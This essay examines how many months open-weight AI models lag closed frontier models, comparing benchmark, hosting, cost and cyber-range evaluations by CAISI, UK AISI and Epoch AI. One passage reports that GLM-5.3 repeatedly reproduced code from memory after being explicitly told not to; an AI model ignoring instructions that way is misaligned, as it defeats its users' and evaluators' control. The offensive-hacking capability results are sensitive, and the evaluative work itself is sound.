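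The method works only if someone tested the first models able to cross each threshold. Suppose a benchmark's records show an open model first reaching 40% in March, but a stronger open model that came out in December was never tested. The measured lag would then be three months too long. For each threshold, the authors considered whether the recorded closed and open models were plausibly the first to cross it, and they rejected the threshold if a missing model would probably have changed the result much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements and recorded its reasons. The authors overruled some of these judgements, always to accept a data point that Claude had rejected. They published the data, code and reasons, so anyone can rerun the study with stricter or looser choices.

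About 110 data points remained, with one smoothed curve drawn through those from public benchmarks and another through those from private ones. The recent ends of the curves put open models roughly 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

The difference between the private and public results is better evidence than the 8 to 10 months alone. Threshold timing tends to give longer lags than matching, because a strong new open model often passes old thresholds along with recent ones. For example, one data point for Kimi K2.5 is about ten months because it was the first open model to pass a threshold that closed models had reached ten months earlier, although it was closer than that to the closed frontier overall. But the same method gives 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, not far from Epoch AI's four, so the extra months on private tests must come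 from the tests or from how people ran them.

The way open models were run may have exaggerated their lag on private tests. The owner of a private benchmark doesn't want its questions to reach a model's developer, so the owner may rent an open Chinese model from another company that promises to keep no data. The authors do this for WeirdML, which they run themselves, and they report that METR and Epoch AI do the same. Hosting companies sometimes introduce bugs that make a model slightly worse, and slight damage is hard to detect. Such bugs would lengthen the measured lag mainly on private tests, where the study did find a longer lag. The authors also acknowledge that some closed developers may have had access to private questions, which would lengthen the lag on those tests too.

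The private and public benchmarks also differ in ways other than secrecy. All three benchmarks that the authors classify as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning is the category with the longest lag. The authors think secrecy matters more, but they say they have too little data to conclude much about categories. Several of the older public benchmarks rely on scores that developers reported themselves.

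The 110 points are spread over 17 benchmarks and about three years, so a few new results could also move the recent end of a curve. V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2 at the time, and the authors were wary of adding CAISI's result because CAISI had run the test under different settings. An official score of 40% would probably have added lags of about five months for thresholds that closed models reached in November 2025, and of eight to nine months for some lower thresholds. On balance, that would have lowered the private figure a little.

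CAISI's result makes it less likely that hosting is the full explanation. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself, checked the setup and still found a lag of eight months. The two projects share only one private benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, so most of their private evidence is independent. CAISI compares countries, but this seems to matter little, because repeating the other study with only Chinese open models gave almost the same results from mid-2024 onwards.

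CAISI's eight-month estimate also relies mostly on public tests, since its two held-out tests have only about 30% of the weight in the table above. If open models gain more from preparation than closed ones, the public tests still inflate V4 Pro's CAISI score, and a lag based on private tests alone would be longer than eight months.

### The argument from real work

The 17-benchmark study also suggests that the lag is probably larger on real work than on private tests, but it presents this as speculation with little basis in its data.

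They take the difference between public and private results as a sign that open developers fail to filter out some test questions, tune their models to the tests, or both. Keeping the questions secret prevents a developer from training on them, but not from training on the same kind of task. Benchmark makers prefer tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers like to train on such tasks for the same reason. A model may therefore be better at private benchmarks than at the less tidy work people want done, such as interpreting a vague request or judging the quality of a long document.

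This too would affect both sides equally unless open developers depended on it more, which the authors think they do. Large closed developers probably have more varied training data and more business customers, whose complaints show where a model fails. They may also care less about benchmark scores. If so, moving from public tests to private ones removes part of the open models' advantage from preparation, and moving from private tests to real work removes more.

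Some indirect evidence supports this. V4 Pro trails on PortBench, which resembles a programmer's job more than an exam does. The AI security firm Irregular found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being explicitly told not to, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular warned that a test which records only success would miss this. A model that relies on remembered code will do well where the solution is already on the web but lose that advantage on a company's unpublished software. However, the newspaper gives no comparable figure for closed models, so the finding doesn't show that open models reproduce code from memory more often than closed ones.

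The argument is plausible but depends heavily on why open models do worse on private tests. If the cause is preparation for benchmarks, the lag should grow again on real work. But if the models were badly hosted during testing, a company that runs them properly on its own servers should see a shorter lag than the private benchmarks suggest.

"Real work" also covers very different situations. A programmer who reads every change can get good results from a weaker model by catching its mistakes. The same model working unsupervised for hours may fail where a better one succeeds. Measuring the lag on real work would require running old closed models and new open ones on the same ordinary jobs, with the same amount of supervision, and none of the estimates above does that.

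### Estimates since July 2026

CAISI's most recent overall figure is below eight months. In an assessment released on 17 July 2026, CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a closed model six months older. A later July assessment of Kimi K3, by UK AISI and CAISI, covers only hacking. The Straits Times reported that NIST has since described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity and estimated that it was around four months behind leading American systems. The context suggests that this figure is also for hacking, but the newspaper's wording is ambiguous.

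CAISI may be slow to publish a new overall figure. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* that CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports no longer appeared.

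Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This is a forecast of the effects of tighter chip controls and of measures to stop developers training on closed models' outputs, not a measurement. The article also cites an Epoch AI finding of a six-to-seven-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which it describes as a gap in intelligence. That figure matches Epoch AI's result for hacking skills, so it is probably not a new overall estimate.

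## The view that no single number describes the lag

Outside tests put GLM-5.2 between 3.4 and 6.7 months behind closed models, while its developer, Z.ai, implied a lag of at most two months. All of these figures are for the same model on its release date, 16 June 2026. The table lists them, and they are calculated from the release dates in Epoch AI's data.

| Measure | Closed model at the same level | Release of that model | Lag |
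|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 16 April 2026 or later | 2 months at most |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, all tests | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 6.1 months |
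| UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 6.7 months |

On this view, no single figure is enough because differences in the measured lag are mostly real. A model can be four months behind on one kind of work and seven months behind on another, so an average of five and a half months describes neither. The lag may also depend on how long the model is allowed to work, who hosts it, and the user's budget and hardware.

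Even within coding, the lag varies. CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language. That puts the lag on this task at over four months, while Z.ai's claim implies two or less.

The gap between one open model and another also varies by test. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 51 points to 44, according to WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026). On PortBench, CAISI gives GLM-5.2 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. The two are also close on SWE-Bench Verified, at 75.3% and 73.6%.

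But the table makes the disagreement look larger than it is. GPT-5.4 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.2 and scored only 2.4 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so GLM-5.2's lag would fall from six months to about three if it did just slightly better on one set of tests than on another. The organisations also used different methods. Better evidence comes from cases where one organisation measured the same model on two kinds of task.

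### Short tasks and long ones

UK AISI did this in July 2026, using 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller set of simulated computer networks. It chose the 70 tasks from a suite of 96 to allow comparison with its older results. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 suit someone with three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

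GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of February at all four difficulty levels. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models were further behind on the simulated networks. The main network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and the model has to complete 32 steps in order. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averaged the number of steps completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, so GLM-5.2's lag was nearly seven months.

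V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 was not among the leading models for hacking even when it was new, so V4 Pro's lag on this test was at least seven months. UK AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore slightly understates the spread in its own results.

A gap between two models that looks small on short tasks can be much larger on long ones. Suppose one model completes each step 98% of the time and another 95% of the time, and a single failure ends the run. The two are hard to tell apart on one step, but on a 32-step task the first finishes 52% of its runs and the second 19%. Real models can often retry a failed step, so the effect is usually weaker than this, but it is still a good reason to expect different lags on short and long tasks.

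UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on. It also can't tell why a model stalls. The model may lack the skill for a particular step, or it may lose track of a long plan, in which case the result would apply to long tasks in general, not just hacking. The test networks also have no active defenders, so they are easier to attack than well-defended real ones.

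The study is more persuasive about change over time. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. Because the same institute tested similar skills throughout, the fall to four to seven months is decent evidence that the lag in hacking narrowed. It doesn't show that the lag narrowed in other capabilities, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about them.

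Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the study under a headline that doesn't mention hacking. The article's first sentence does mention it, but anyone who read only the headline would mistake a result about one skill for a result about AI in general.

### Several lags within one skill

Even for hacking alone, the lag depends on the test. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's own test results. On CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It was behind both on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks.

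Anthropic also ran ExploitBench, comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a closed model it had made available to selected firms in April. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 fully succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. If the attempts were independent, chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the two models were about level and the lag was about four months. Anthropic sells closed models and was arguing that the release of GLM-5.3 was concerning, so it had a reason to stress how capable GLM-5.3 was.

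In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry gives GLM-5.3 a lag of six to seven months on Epoch AI's hacking index, which is longer than Anthropic's figure. The size of the disagreement may depend on the date he counted from. He published in mid-October, and six to seven months before that is March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. If he counted from October, he and Anthropic roughly agree, but if he counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, they disagree by two or three months.

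A test by the evaluation company Vals supports the idea that open models fall further behind as tasks get harder. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, Vals built two simulated company networks and counted how many goals each model achieved. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% overall and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 goals and DeepSeek's achieved 21, a gap of 19 percentage points compared with 8 overall. Two scenarios are very few, but UK AISI found the same pattern on its networks.

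### Tasks that involve images

Epoch AI's furniture test suggests that the lag also varies between hacking, text and images. Testers assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture, sometimes making deliberate mistakes, and took 60 photos as they worked. The model receives a photo, the official instructions, and tools for zooming in and programming. It has to decide whether there is a mistake and, if so, identify the step and describe the problem.

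Epoch AI gives two lags for one open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's image test, Kimi K3 was the best open model and about seven months behind the closed frontier, according to IT之家's *让 AI 学会“挑刺*, a Chinese news report. In overall capability, Epoch AI put it about 4.4 months behind.

The 4.4-month lag is also close to Epoch AI's average from May, so the longer lags on hacking and furniture more likely come from open models' weakness on those tasks than from a general widening of the gap since then.

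The seven-month figure is rough, though. The best closed score rose from 28% in November 2025 to 80% in September 2026, or about five points a month. On 60 photos, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, or two and a half months of progress at that pace. The real uncertainty may be larger because photos of the same bookcase or table aren't fully independent. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* reports Epoch AI's own caution that 60 photos from three builds make it hard to know how far the results apply to other physical tasks.

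IT之家 notes that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, two of the best-known open models, don't accept images. They therefore have no results on image tests, and someone who needs a model to read photographs can't use either, however small their lag on text.

### When months fail altogether

Kimi K3 also shows how little a lag in months can convey when the score gap is wide. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser and gives partial credit for progress on each. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3, 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached the highest level on none of the 41 tasks, and the leading American models reached it on about 20.

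On UK AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models completed 28.5. UK AISI and CAISI described Kimi K3 as significantly below the latest closed models and did not give a lag in months.

ExploitBench scores give a minimum lag in months. In an earlier run, CAISI scored GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, at 40.7%. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K3's score of 32% nearly three months before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. The true lag could be longer, because an older closed model may have passed that score first. "At least three months behind" is roughly right, and it makes Kimi K3 look much better than a comparison of 32% with 76% does.

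Measuring the lag in months also fails in the opposite case, when an open model is ahead. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 came first among all models, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, a test of long coding tasks. It came second in the web-development ranking on Arena, a site where people compare the output of different models. No closed model had reached GLM-5.2's score on PostTrainBench, so there was no lag to measure. Counting this as a lag of zero would hide the lead, and leaving it out of an average would make open models look worse than they are.

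Open models aren't consistently further behind on hacking than they are overall. CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind on hacking, while Kimi K3 looks worse on hacking than on most other things. This rules out a fixed correction for each skill, such as adding two months to the overall figure for hacking, which would have solved part of the problem.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results could come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. Anthropic's systems block advanced hacking requests, so the outputs would contain plenty of general knowledge and ordinary programming but little about hacking. This explanation is speculative, and the accusation it relies on is unproven. If the explanation is right, the lag on a given skill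 depends partly on which outputs a developer could collect, and it could differ from one open model to the next.

### How test conditions change the result

Evaluators also have to decide how much work a model may do before they stop it. On the 32-step network, GLM-5.2 reached the seventh step with slightly fewer tokens than any other model UK AISI tested. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If UK AISI had stopped every run at that point, GLM-5.2 would have looked level with Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. With 100 million tokens, it was level with Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months.

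Raising the token limit doesn't always change the lag. When UK AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million on the short tasks, and used all 96 tasks, it matched the open models with the same closed ones as before. A higher limit mostly affects the lag when one model can keep making progress and the other can't.

The wording of a prompt can matter just as much. For three school mathematics contests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai with instructions to give an explanation, a short final answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5 to 10% lower without this prompt. On one contest, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% with it, ahead of Opus 4.8 and V4 Pro, which both scored 97.1%. A drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2 below both.

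CAISI was right to use the prompt, since a careful user would try the developer's recommended settings first. But evaluators differ in how much they do to get the best out of a model. UK AISI made no special effort to do this for open models and thinks its setup probably underestimates them slightly.

Evaluators also have to choose how to host an open model, a choice they mostly don't face with closed models because the developers run those or license others to do so. As with V4 Pro, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on servers it controlled and checked the setup by reproducing some of the developer's scores. It stored the weights at 8 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory, because Z.ai appears to serve the model to its customers that way. CAISI warns that tests run through a hosted service may give different results.

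Reproducing published scores catches large faults better than small ones. A fault that spoils one response in a hundred would lower a score on single questions by at most one point, too little to notice. If a spoiled response ended the run, the same fault would ruin more than a quarter of runs on a 32-step task. Poor hosting could therefore lengthen the lag on long tasks while the model's exam results look normal.

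UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Its overall hacking score comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks and a wider range of skills, so Kimi K3's score has a larger margin of error.

Small differences between runs can also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July evaluation and 24.4% in the joint assessment later that month. This three-point difference is small compared with the gap to the leading American models, but it is over a third of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

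Finally, the closed model in the comparison may not be the one that customers can use. For the hacking tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. This is the right way to measure what closed models can do, but the public versions may refuse the same tasks. For members of the public doing security work, the practical lag may therefore be shorter than the published one, and an open model could even be the better tool.

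### Cost and hardware

Most evaluators give every model a similar number of tokens, but a user is more likely to have a fixed amount of money. Comparing models on the same budget gives different results because open models are usually cheaper. UK AISI calculated that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models through other companies, so actual costs may differ.

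In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, according to Mediafax. The price of one OpenAI attempt would therefore pay for 5 to 23 DeepSeek attempts.

More attempts can make up for much of a model's unreliability. Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's whole network in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of theirs. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65). Such a model is far behind the two closed models if each gets one attempt, but about level with them if it gets ten cheap attempts to their one expensive attempt.

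Extra attempts help only if the user can tell which one succeeded. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can, but someone who asks for ten legal memos has to read all ten. They also don't help when the chance of success is zero or close to it. On the highest level of ExploitBench, where Kimi K3 failed all 41 tasks, a larger budget might not have helped.

Hardware produces a separate lag, because most people can't run the leading open models at home, even though they are free to download. At 8 bits per weight, a model needs about one gigabyte of memory for every billion weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the best open models of mid-2025, has 235 billion weights, so it needs about 235 gigabytes. A good graphics card for a home computer has about 24 or 32 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips.

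In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched earlier frontier performance within a year. Two months later, it put the average lag for open models of any size at 3.5 months. The first figure is an upper limit and both are now old, so the ratio between them is uncertain. But a hospital that wants to keep patient records on an ordinary office computer, or a government concerned about what people can run at home, should expect a longer lag than the average suggests.

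### When an average is defensible

One objection to this view is that decision-makers need a summary. A minister or a head of security can't read a separate lag for every skill, budget and type of computer. If researchers refuse to give an overall figure, the minister will probably take one from a headline, and that figure may well be the lag for hacking alone.

Apart from Z.ai's own claim, the estimates of GLM-5.2's lag all fall between three and seven months. That is enough to reject the idea that the model had caught up with the best closed models or was a year or more behind them. The difference between three months and seven is unimportant for many purposes, such as deciding whether a policy on closed models will still matter in two years.

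An overall figure has some meaning because skills are related. The ECI predicted METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, which suggests that much of what makes a model good at one task makes it good at others. UK AISI's short tasks provide more limited evidence of this, since GLM-5.2 matched the same closed models at every difficulty level.

An average is easiest to defend when its tasks resemble the work the decision is about. A company that mostly wants help with short programming jobs can reasonably use an average over coding tests, but not one that weights hacking and school mathematics as heavily as software. Averages are also useful for tracking change. If an evaluator keeps the same tests and conditions, a fall in the average lag from eight months to five is informative even if neither number matches the lag on any particular task.

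Anyone who reports the average lag should also give the range. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, gives one range for public tests and another for private ones. Two ranges are almost as easy to remember as one number, and they show that the measured lag depends on the kind of test.

Even a well-calculated average lag is the wrong summary for some decisions. A security team wants to fix weaknesses before an open model can exploit them. If the lag is four months on short hacking tasks and seven on attacks against whole networks, a plan based on the average of five and a half would be six weeks late for the short tasks. The team should plan for four months, or less if attackers can afford many attempts. A company choosing a model has little use for a lag in months, because it needs to know whether the open model does the company's own tasks well enough at an acceptable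 price. It can find out by trying the model on a sample of those tasks.

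## How the choice of benchmark changes the estimate

Each benchmark in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, taken alone, would suggest a different lag. In May 2026, CAISI published the model's scores on nine benchmarks alongside those of Claude Opus 4.6, released 2.6 months before V4 Pro, and GPT-5.5, released one day before it. V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks, worse on four, and about equally well on GPQA Diamond.

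| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Lag it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | None |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% | Under 2.6 months |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% | Under 2.6 months |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% | Under 2.6 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% | About 2.6 months |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% | 2.6 to 8.5 months |
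| ARC-AGI-2 | 46% | 63% | 79% | 4.4 to 5 months |
| PortBench | 44% | 60% | 78% | Over 2.6 months |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | 71% | Over 2.6 months |

V4 Pro's lag on SWE-Bench Verified is at most 8.5 months, because GPT-5, released that much earlier, scored only 63% when CAISI tested it in late 2025.

The ARC-AGI-2 figure comes from other organisations' scores. In early December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize (2025) had verified was Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November, with 37.6%. R&D World listed OpenAI's own figure of 52.9% for GPT-5.2, released on 11 December. V4 Pro's 46% falls between the two. CAISI calculates the score differently from ARC Prize, but V4 Pro would probably fall between the same two models under either method. A comment under *How far behind are open models?* gives official scores of about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5,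 both six points above CAISI's. Adding six points to V4 Pro's score would bring it to 52%, still just below GPT-5.2.

The PortBench and hacking scores are harder to convert into months, because newer closed models don't always do much better on these tests. In CAISI's July report, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61% on PortBench, hardly more than the older Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8, another strong closed model, by about as much as Opus 4.6 leads V4 Pro, so a gap of that size doesn't by itself mean that a developer is many months behind.

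The lag is 2.6 months or less based on the first five tests alone, which is close to DeepSeek's own account, and nearly five months based on ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's eight-month estimate must therefore come mostly from PortBench, the hacking challenges and the older tests in its statistical fit. V4 Pro beats GPT-5 on all four tests for which CAISI has published scores for both, and very probably on ARC-AGI-2 as well, where GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, scored 17.6%, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*.

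### Contamination and tuning

Questions from a public test can accidentally get into a model's training data, because people post them with answers on the same websites and code repositories where developers collect training text. Developers can find and delete exact copies, but reworded and translated versions are harder to catch.

Developers can tune a model to a benchmark without any leaked questions. They now train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can easily raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely imitate the ones in the test. The model gets better at that kind of task, so the higher score partly reflects real improvement, but a buyer whose work looks different will benefit less than the score suggests.

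V4 Pro's scores fit this explanation but don't prove it. V4 Pro matches or beats Opus 4.6 on five tests, all of them public, and is well behind on both held-out tests. However, three of the five are mathematics contests that hardly separate any of the models. FrontierScience isn't much better at separating them, since GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap closed model, also scored 74% there, ahead of Opus 4.6.

People who follow open models closely often suspect that benchmarks overstate how capable these models are. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind and did better on benchmarks than in practice. One reason he gave was that its published scores all came from runs at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of closed models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suggested that open models sometimes generalise less well than closed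 ones, citing UK AISI's finding of a larger gap on simulated networks than on short hacking tasks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells closed models. Both views are informed impressions, and neither author measured how much of the scores came from tuning.

### Saturation

Once models score near 100% on a test, a large difference in ability produces almost no difference in score. CAISI's overall estimate puts Opus 4.6 ahead of V4 Pro by 199 points, or 1.15 units of ability in the Rasch equation. Suppose all the tasks in a test are equally hard. For a model 1.15 units better than V4 Pro, the equation predicts a score of 73% if V4 Pro scores 46%, but 98.7% if V4 Pro scores 96%. On PUMaC, which has 55 problems, the difference between 96% and 98.7% would be one or two problems.

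In CAISI's July table, V4 Pro scores 95.7% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scores 95.0%, a difference small enough to be easily lost in noise. Anyone who measured the lag with SMT 2025 would conclude that V4 Pro had caught up with one of the strongest closed models of the spring. On PortBench, however, Mythos Preview scores 80% and V4 Pro 44%.

Saturation therefore shortens the measured lag even if nobody has tuned a model to the test. The lag should lengthen again on public tests that are still hard, and in April 2026 it appeared to. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the gap remained wide on the hardest reasoning and coding tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the three best open models scored 34% to 36% and GPT-5.5 scored 44%. These questions are public, so secrecy can't explain the gap.

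Tests can also be too hard. If every model scores close to zero, they all look equal again, and a lag can't be measured until a model starts to succeed.

### Weighting

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries describing each model with four abilities instead of one. If models do have different mixtures of abilities, an overall score depends on how much each ability counts. The weights given to each benchmark would hardly matter if every benchmark measured the same ability, since any mixture of tests would then give roughly the same ranking.

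CAISI's form of item response theory makes the effect of the weights easy to check. Because it assumes that success rises with ability in the same way on every task, it ranks models that took the same tests by their weighted average scores. Applied to the nine scores above, different weights give these gaps between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro:

| Weighting | Opus 4.6's lead in average score |
|---|---|
| CAISI's: five domains count equally | 7.7 points |
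| All nine tests count equally | 4.8 points |
| CAISI's, without ARC-AGI-2 | 5.3 points |
| CAISI's, without ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking test | 0.6 points |
| Only the held-out tests, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench | 16.5 points |

ARC-AGI-2 makes up a fifth of CAISI's weighting and contributes 3.4 of the 7.7 points. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attributed the large difference in CAISI's overall scores to the same three tests that the fourth row leaves out. The two models are almost level without those tests, which supports their explanation.

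But a smaller gap in points doesn't always mean a shorter lag. Closed models improved on ARC-AGI-2 from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025 to 63% for Opus 4.6 in February, so V4 Pro could be 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and still be level with models only about two months older. Removing the test would narrow the gap in points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, but it could also make V4 Pro look worse against GPT-5, because ARC-AGI-2 is probably the test on which V4 Pro beats GPT-5 most clearly. The weight on ARC-AGI-2 may therefore have shortened CAISI's estimate, while the weight on PortBench and hacking lengthened it.

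How issues are weighted within a single test also matters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) includes results from a test that counts how many known issues a model finds. GLM-5.3, the best open model, found 51.5% of them, slightly fewer than Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found 42 of the 47 serious issues, more than any of those three. GPT-6 Astra found more of both, with 77.4% of all issues and 45 of the serious ones. GLM-5.3 therefore trails all four closed models if every issue counts equally, but trails only GPT-6 Astra if just the serious issues count.

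How answers are scored can also change the result. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) proposes new ways to score the stages of CTI-REALM, a cybersecurity benchmark. On the first stage, the median is 0.63 for open models and 0.43 for closed ones under the benchmark's own scoring, but 0.63 and 0.70 under the new scoring. The third stage also changes from an open lead to a closed one. Under the new scoring, the best open and best closed models are within 0.04 of each other at every stage, so comparing only those models would show almost no gap.

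### Who ran the tests

Two scores on the same benchmark aren't comparable if different evaluators ran it under different conditions. R&D World's list from December 2025 gives OpenAI's own score of 80.0% for GPT-5.2 on SWE-Bench Verified. CAISI measured 81% for GPT-5.5, which came out over four months later. Comparing the two scores would suggest that OpenAI had hardly improved. But CAISI warns that its scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent program and its token limits.

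The same problem affects any lag calculated from a collection of published scores. *How far behind are open models?* includes an audit of all 17 of its benchmarks, which asks whether one independent evaluator ran every model under comparable conditions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the audit after one round of web research per benchmark, and the authors edited it lightly. Its verdicts are:

| Verdict | Public benchmarks | Private benchmarks |
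|---|---|---|
| Yes | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME | WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR time horizons |
| Mostly, with a reservation | Aider Polyglot, Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 |
| No | GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Terminal-Bench | None |

Developers themselves reported about 70% of the scores for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and they gave their models different numbers of worked examples. For Humanity's Last Exam, Epoch AI's collection had almost no open Chinese models, so the authors added five by hand from public and self-reported sources. Every score counted as an open model catching up on that test comes from those five models. Developers choose the settings for their own tests, so self-reported scores are more likely to be too high than too low, which would make open models appear to catch up sooner.

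Doubts about private tests mostly concern closed models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. ARC Prize has to send its semi-private puzzles to the companies that run commercial models. Developers of closed models receive the puzzles through their own services, while open models usually run on other companies' services, so any leak is more likely to help a closed model.

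Both errors widen the difference between the study's public and private results. Generous self-reported scores shorten the measured lag on public tests, and exposure of the questions lengthens it on private ones. Some of the difference between four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones may therefore come from poor data. Repeating the calculation with only the six benchmarks in the top row, three public and three private, would test this. If the difference remained about as large, poor data would no longer be a good explanation for it.

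### CAISI's estimates of May and July

CAISI's overall estimate of the lag fell from about eight months for V4 Pro in May to about six for GLM-5.2 in July. CAISI changed the tests as well as the model, so the drop doesn't by itself show that open models are catching up. It removed ARC-AGI-2, which left no test of abstract reasoning, and added the hacking test ExploitBench. If CAISI still weighted every domain equally, each of the other four domains made up a quarter of the July estimate, up from a fifth in May.

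GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score almost the same on most of the tests they share:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3% | 32% |
| PortBench | 41.7% | 43.8% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3% | 73.6% |
| FrontierScience | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.4% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 97.1% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 95.7% |

Seven of the eight differences are about two points or less. The exception is hacking, where GLM-5.2 leads by seven points, but CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from only some of the challenges. V4 Pro has no ExploitBench score.

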